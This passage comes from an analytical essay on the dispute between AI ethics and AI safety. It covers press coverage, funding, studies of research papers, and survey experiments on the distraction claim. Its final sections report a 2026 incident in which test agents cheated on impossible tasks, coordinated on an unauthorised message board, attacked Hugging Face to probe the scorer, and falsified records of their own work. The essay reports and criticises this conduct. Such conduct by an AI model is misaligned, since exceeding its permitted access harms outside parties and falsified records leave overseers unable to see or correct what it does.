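In the remaining comment, James Herbert posted a ChatGPT analysis that described the article's tone as sceptical of EA and mixed on AI safety. That description sounds plausible, but the analysis is not useful evidence about Tiku's wording because it cites phrases, such as "legitimate field" and "extremely improbable scenario", that do not appear in the text Anchorage Daily News republished.

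### Bender's objection to "schism"

No AI ethics researcher appears to have criticised Tiku by name over either article, though they did criticise other journalists. Gebru told The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, that Steven Johnson had talked to executives at AI start-ups for a New York Times article and treated language models as magical beings instead of things people had made. Tiku's articles do not have this fault, and the April guide included the ethicists' version of the complaint.

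Emily Bender's essay *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, published on Medium in July 2023, is the closest thing to a response from the ethics side. Bender objects to the word "schism" because it implies that the two camps were once a single group, which she says they never were. She names no journalist, and Tiku does not use the word in either article, so the essay is not a reply to Tiku. But Bender's argument can be applied to Tiku's articles, which also describe the relation between the camps.

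The history mostly supports Bender. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and alignment to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. They add that the two communities have often had little to do with each other.

Tiku's April guide is largely consistent with this history. It lists the ethicists separately and treats AI safety as a newer field that took over an existing phrase. Its introduction fits less well because it presents the factions as subcultures of "Silicon Valley's insular AI sector". Many ethicists worked at universities or non-profits and criticised that sector from outside. "Factions" also suggests parts of a single body, though less strongly than "schism". Tiku's July report mostly avoids this problem because it describes a movement and its critics rather than two halves of one community.

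Bender's essay went well beyond history, and Bristow and colleagues cite it for the claims that the alignment camp's concerns are rooted in eugenics and contain nothing of value. Anyone who accepts both claims will think that even listing AI safety alongside AI ethics in a guide is too generous. The claim that the concerns have no value is much harder to accept than Bender's point about history, because the origin of an idea does not show whether it is correct. A method for detecting when a chatbot deceives its users would be valuable whatever its inventor thought about the far future.

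In *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna set out to expose the industry's hype. They told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that AI's boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin. On this view, three of the April guide's four groups are really one. All three believe that extremely powerful AI is possible and perhaps near. But some of them want to build it and others want governments to forbid it, and that difference matters to regulators.

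Bender has not softened her position since. According to Tech Policy Lab's *TPL in the Media*, she argued in The Guardian in October 2026 that talk of superintelligent AI was distracting people from the real danger. In May 2026 a speaker on Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, similarly complained that Senator Bernie Sanders had mentioned data centres and labour at an event but spent most of it on "doomerism".

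The word "schism" has also survived. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a "growing schism" between the camps. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) call it a persistent "divide", which is the better word because it doesn't imply that the camps were once united.

### The "false binary"

Bender thought the camps had too little in common to have split. Bristow and colleagues, by contrast, call the two-camp picture a false binary and think the camps share too much to be treated as opposites. They describe the picture only as a stereotype that affects public debate, and advise readers who are short of time to skip their account of it.

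They cite Tiku's July report among their sources for the stereotype, using it for the ethics camp's grievance about resources: that the alignment camp is better organised and has been more effective at recruiting college students. They do not adopt the grievance, and they note that some people in alignment dispute the imbalance. Gertler's figures help explain how both sides could be sincere, because student activities were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending but could still look enormous to a researcher who had trouble raising any money.

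Bristow and colleagues also say that traditional and social media overstate the conflict, and that the stereotypes could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Their worry comes from political science. When people sort themselves into exclusive groups, they find it easier to caricature each other, and fewer members will publicly agree with the other side. The paper calls those who do "surprising validators" and encourages researchers in both camps to take on that role.

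This criticism applies only partly to Tiku. In the guide, she describes four groups and acknowledges that they are fluid, and the July report is mostly about people who do not fit neatly into either camp. But neither article mentions a policy that both camps supported. For example, both omit that Gebru and her co-authors had agreed with parts of the pause letter.

The paper's comments on language apply more directly. Reserving "safety" for the risk of extinction implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. "Ethics" is misleading too, since longtermism is a position in moral philosophy. Tiku used both labels as headings in April. It would be hard to write about the dispute without them, which is why Bristow and colleagues kept a version of them.

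The picture of two opposed camps is false mainly as a description of individuals. Bristow and colleagues accept that the camps disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that many other disputes follow from this one. *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, published in 2024, describes them as "overlapping communities" with a widespread basis of goodwill. Some critics reject the idea of bridging the divide or finding value on both sides. Bristow and colleagues think these critics are a minority, but they withheld the references because the subject is sensitive, so readers cannot identify the critics.

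### Politico follows the money

Three months after Tiku reported on Open Philanthropy's funding at universities, Bordelon examined its funding in Washington. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The three senators who led Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

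Bordelon does not mention Tiku, but notes that the movement had spread at Stanford and other universities. Venkatasubramanian called it "a smart move" to reach students early, before their views became fixed. He and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also explained how the distraction might work, in more detail than Gebru's five words in the July report allowed. Raji feared that a focus on extinction would lead Congress to require licences for advanced AI. Only a few companies could easily meet the conditions, so the law would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors without addressing bias or privacy.

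This argument is better than the general complaint about attention, because it names a policy and who would gain from it. It is also easier to answer. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones, which build less dangerous systems. Many experts disputed this, according to Bordelon. But Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing in June because it looked like "picking winners", and his opposition does not fit the theory that Anthropic was behind the idea.

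Bordelon's report gives stronger evidence of the fellows' access than of their influence. Horizon said it did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks. Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said that the programme valued ideological diversity. Some fellows had little to do with AI law. The one in Senator Todd Young's office worked mainly on biotechnology, and the one at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Others probably had more influence, but Bordelon did not identify a provision that any fellow had changed.

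The charge became stronger as others repeated it. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon quoted critics who thought the arrangement was hidden, but learned where many of the fellows worked from Horizon's own website.

Bordelon and Tiku both showed that one donor had paid for an unusually large share of a young field, which the public had good reason to know, but they didn't show that the money created the disagreement. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats financial interests as a contributing factor but calls it simplistic to explain the divide by them alone. This seems right. Edwards, for example, is a sceptic despite having Open Philanthropy funding.

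### Other maps of the dispute

Other writers gave their own accounts of the sides in the dispute after April 2023. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) divides the field into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. In early 2024 a column in the British magazine Prospect described a debate between doomers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Neither piece cites Tiku's guide, and Semafor had described "factions" before the guide appeared, so the shared vocabulary is not evidence of Tiku's influence.

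| Map | Groups | Place of OpenAI or Sam Altman | Place of the ethicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| April guide | AI Safety, AGI Believers, AI Doomers, AI Ethicists | AGI Believers | One of four groups |
| Schneier and Sanders | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors | Altman is among the warriors | The reformers |
| Prospect | Doomers, accelerationists | Doomers sat on OpenAI's board | Outside the debate, as critics of both groups |

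Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, put everyone who fears extinction into one group, from Hinton and Bengio to the admirers of Bankman-Fried. Another of their groups, the warriors, talks about national security and competition with China. The April guide leaves these arguments out, which is a gap because they can persuade politicians who care about neither extinction nor bias. But Schneier and Sanders are less even-handed than Tiku. They say they agree with the reformers, and they state as fact that Google dismissed Gebru for pointing out the risks of large models, an account Google disputed.

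They also argue that society can tackle more than one problem at a time, but warn against letting talk of extinction "strategically distract" from immediate concerns. These statements are compatible only if the distraction comes from how people use the fear of extinction and not from the fear itself. In that case the remedy would be to watch what companies ask for when they talk about extinction, and researchers could keep studying the risk.

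The Prospect column cites a Washington Post article from April 2023, but not the guide. The article, which Tiku wrote with Kevin Schaul and Szu Yu Chen, presents an analysis by the Post and the Allen Institute for AI of the websites in a large collection of training text. The column uses the analysis to argue that AI systems learn mostly from the rich world, and that the question of whose knowledge they leave out is more immediate than killer AI.

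## What studies and later events show about the divide

Tiku and the other writers who described the dispute relied mostly on public statements by prominent people. Researchers have since counted papers and run survey experiments, and in 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its own AI agents. The evidence suggests that the two fields are less separate than the public quarrel implies. It also casts doubt on one version of the distraction claim and makes the July report's phrase "a purely hypothetical risk" seem outdated.

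### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller carried out the larger study of research papers, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that weren't really about either subject, which left 6,442.

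Each paper's score is the share of its matches that are safety matches, so 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scores 0.75, which makes it "mixed". Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, and the rest split almost evenly between the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller then scored the authors in the same way and measured homophily, which here means the share of collaborations that stay within one group. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, it was 83.1%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if authors in two equal groups chose their partners at random. Roytburg and Miller call this the "starkest evidence" of a schism.

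But 51% of those same authors were mixed, meaning they had used both vocabularies across several papers. A researcher might publish on biased hiring software one year and on unreliable chatbots the next, and each paper could still count as pure. This fits Bristow and colleagues' argument that the two-camp picture is a false binary, at least for individuals.

The paper does not explain how the 83.1% figure treats mixed authors. By its rules, a pure author in either field has never written a paper with a keyword from the other. Every paper has at least one keyword, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together. If the calculation had covered only pure authors, homophily would have been 100%.

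Homophily was published as 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. For every collaboration across the divide, there were thus 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Together these give (2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%, which is exactly the overall figure, with no third group included. The calculation therefore seems to have put mixed authors on one side or the other, presumably the side they leaned towards. If so, Roytburg and Miller are wrong to describe four-fifths of collaborations as being between people "exclusively focused" on one field.

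The measure is also partly circular. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their scores and push them to the same side. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling breaks the link between a label and the papers that produced it, so the check cannot determine how much of the 83.1% is automatic. The simpler finding that most papers used one vocabulary, while about half of the regular authors used both, is more reliable.

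Even that result depends on the keywords used to classify papers. In a fuller version from December 2025, Roytburg and Miller list "AI transparency" under safety and "transparency" under ethics, so the phrase "AI transparency" alone could make a paper count as mixed. "Testing" and "validation" count as safety terms, so many of the people on the safety side were probably engineers working on reliability, with no particular view about extinction.

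Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authors it takes to connect two people. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, which suggests some separation. But they could connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from within ethics. Safety authors were better connected, with 23.6% of their pairs connected within five steps. By seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

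The paper's warning that the two fields depend on a few go-betweens is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the share was still 52.9% after shuffling. Most research networks depend heavily on a few prolific people, and this one would have done so even without a dispute between the fields.

The study also excludes journals, preprints that never reached a conference, and company reports. It therefore provides little evidence about the student groups and web forums that Tiku covered in July, where much of the argument about extinction took place.

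### Problems the fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two fields study. They collected 3,550 papers up to July 2025, including every paper from two leading conferences on AI ethics since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference dealt only with AI safety, so they took safety papers from an earlier survey, from 35 laboratories and other organisations, including Anthropic and MIRI, and from some individual researchers. One of the pair then read each title and abstract and assigned the paper up to three categories of risk.

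Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers covered how algorithms manage workers and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. Safety papers covered AI systems that improve themselves and agents that collude. But both fields worked on transparency, reproducibility, and weak governance.

Ethics and safety researchers often studied the same subject with different goals. An ethics researcher who studies explanations may want a person refused a loan to learn what they could change, while a safety researcher may want to look inside a model to monitor or control it. Both groups also worried about unreliable benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), but ethics researchers typically asked whether the tests measured fairness, while safety researchers asked whether they measured dangerous abilities. Both groups would benefit if a company published more about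 its models and tests, although neither would get everything it wanted.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two fields had grown more similar, mainly because the language of safety papers had moved towards that of ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may have made scientific prose more uniform in general, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the ideas have converged.

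The researchers counted papers as ethics because of where they appeared, and as safety largely because of who wrote them. This built part of the divide into the comparison and made it likely to find differences. The shared concerns are therefore more convincing than the contrasts, although the researchers were looking for common ground and a single person did the classification. They acknowledge that their selection may be biased.

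Neither study measured hostility between the camps or whether articles like Tiku's made it worse. People who work on the same problem can still distrust each other's motives and funders. Gebru and Yudkowsky could disagree just as sharply even if every other researcher moved freely between the fields.

### Does extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction claim can refer to public concern, money or legislators' time, and each can shift separately. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested the effect on public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to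 rewrite real news items in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated several statements about AI on how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed their ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

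| Experiment in 2024 | Participants | Capability, 1–5 scale | Likelihood, 1–10 scale | Impact, 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | Not measured | Not measured |
| May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Not measured | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

If reading about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. The fall of 0.42 in May narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June estimate is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale unlikely. The only change that remained significant after correction was the rise in February, when reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think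 AI could cause immediate harm.

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on a scale of one to five. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This is roughly what one would expect about public concern from Gertler's climate analogy.

The experiments are a limited test of the distraction claim. Participants read five items once, whereas the public has been reading about killer AI for years. They also rated each risk separately, so they could rate two dangers as equally serious without having to choose between them. Gebru's complaint that the conversation was "hijacked" is about which subjects people discuss, and those can change even if people's private opinions don't.

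In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title. On the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, treated the finding as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence against the claim about public concern, but they did not test the other claims.

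The evidence on money is much thinner. In late 2023 *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn’t*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered policy, internet searches and funding, and argued that distraction was unlikely. Nobody can observe what donors would have done if they had never worried about extinction. But Open Philanthropy chose AI risk from among causes such as pandemics and global health, so its money would otherwise probably have gone to one of those rather than to Gebru's institute. The complaint is stronger when applied to people, because a computer science student who joins an alignment group might otherwise have studied biased software.

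Conference paper counts do not show a collapse in ethics research. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more pure ethics papers (2,959) than pure safety papers (2,874). The combined yearly total for both fields rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. Ethics research might still have grown faster without competition from safety research.

The claim about legislators' time is the hardest to test, and probably the most important. Venkatasubramanian's fear that Congress would act only once could come true even if voters cared mostly about bias and jobs, so a public survey would not detect it. Roytburg and Miller argue that policy documents already show the same split. They say the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 largely neglects bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics do not cover catastrophe. That is a little unfair to the safety report, which has sections on bias, privacy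 and copyright. A better test would be to track particular bills and see whether legislators dropped provisions on present harms when they added provisions on extinction.

### The agents of July 2026

The July report's phrase "a purely hypothetical risk" drew criticism outside the EA movement's own forums. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 journal article on how people assess risk in public debate, quoted it and called Tiku's report dismissive of existential risk. That is a fair reaction to the phrase, though harsh on the report as a whole. In 2023 the safety camp had few striking examples of AI systems escaping control outside experiments, but it now has a much better one.

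In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It used AI agents, which are language-model programs that can run commands and work through long tasks by themselves. A flaw in the test made some of the tasks impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had begun communicating on an unauthorised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

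The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks. Many joined it because doing so seemed likely to help the other agents. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsified entries. They were trying to fool the scorer, which they expected to check how they had reached their answers, although OpenAI had never set up such a check.

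OpenAI invited the investigation, limited it mostly to 7–13 July, and could remove confidential details from the published version. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and said they had noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Because there was so much material, they used AI agents to read most of it, though they said the agents were often unreliable. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the main events are not in serious doubt.

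According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat.

### Edwards's forecast

Edwards told Tiku that humans in the loop would prevent an AI takeover for 20 or 30 years. The attack is directly relevant to that forecast, but one incident in the third year cannot refute a forecast that runs until 2043 or 2053. The agents attacked a few organisations, which is very far from taking over every computer that matters.

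But his reason looks weaker. OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company had people in the loop in the ordinary sense, since its staff designed the tests, started them and could stop them, but this did not help while nobody knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

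Hugging Face eventually interrupted the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, although many had already stopped a day earlier for reasons the investigators could not determine. One could reasonably say that people noticed and regained control before anything terrible happened. But because the agents were trying to pass a test, this is less reassuring than it would be if they had tried to avoid shutdown and failed.

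### Whose failure was it?

The two camps' old disagreement reappeared in arguments over the incident. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins argued that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, and that alarmed commentators had repeated the industry's own story about how powerful its products were. This resembles the ethicists' complaint in Tiku's April guide that apocalyptic talk helps companies market AI. Higgins was right about the restrictions, but he also denied that the agents had been "cheating" or "hacking". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that they broke into another company's servers and treated this as out of bounds in their own reasoning.

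There is stronger evidence for blaming the company. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) highlighted a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the models were not being monitored properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Ethicists had long argued that such decisions deserve more scrutiny than the machines do. But the employees had the kind of worry AI safety researchers have, and they wanted closer supervision of the models.

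Levine told Tiku that both kinds of harm come from systems not doing what their programmers intended. That fits this case better than it fit the artists' complaint, because OpenAI did not intend the attack. But OpenAI chose the schedule, and a regulator could hold it responsible for that choice without deciding whether its agents have goals in any deep sense.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents in a widely read account of "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" but called Patel's account dangerously misleading because of its language. Marcus reproduced Seth's post in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). Bender and Mitchell had given Tiku a similar warning about LaMDA in 2022. The warning is a good one, but the case for taking the incident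 seriously depends on what the agents did to other people's computers, not on how people describe them.

People inside the field have drawn much darker conclusions. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Coxon cited the speed of progress combined with the lack of a reliable way to control these systems.

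The incident supports some parts of the argument for existential risk more than others. It shows that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not want, gain access nobody gave them, and interfere with the records people would use to catch them. It does not show that they wanted power for its own sake or could have defeated a determined effort to stop them. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. Loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical, but the claim that it could lead to extinction still depends on predictions about more capable systems.
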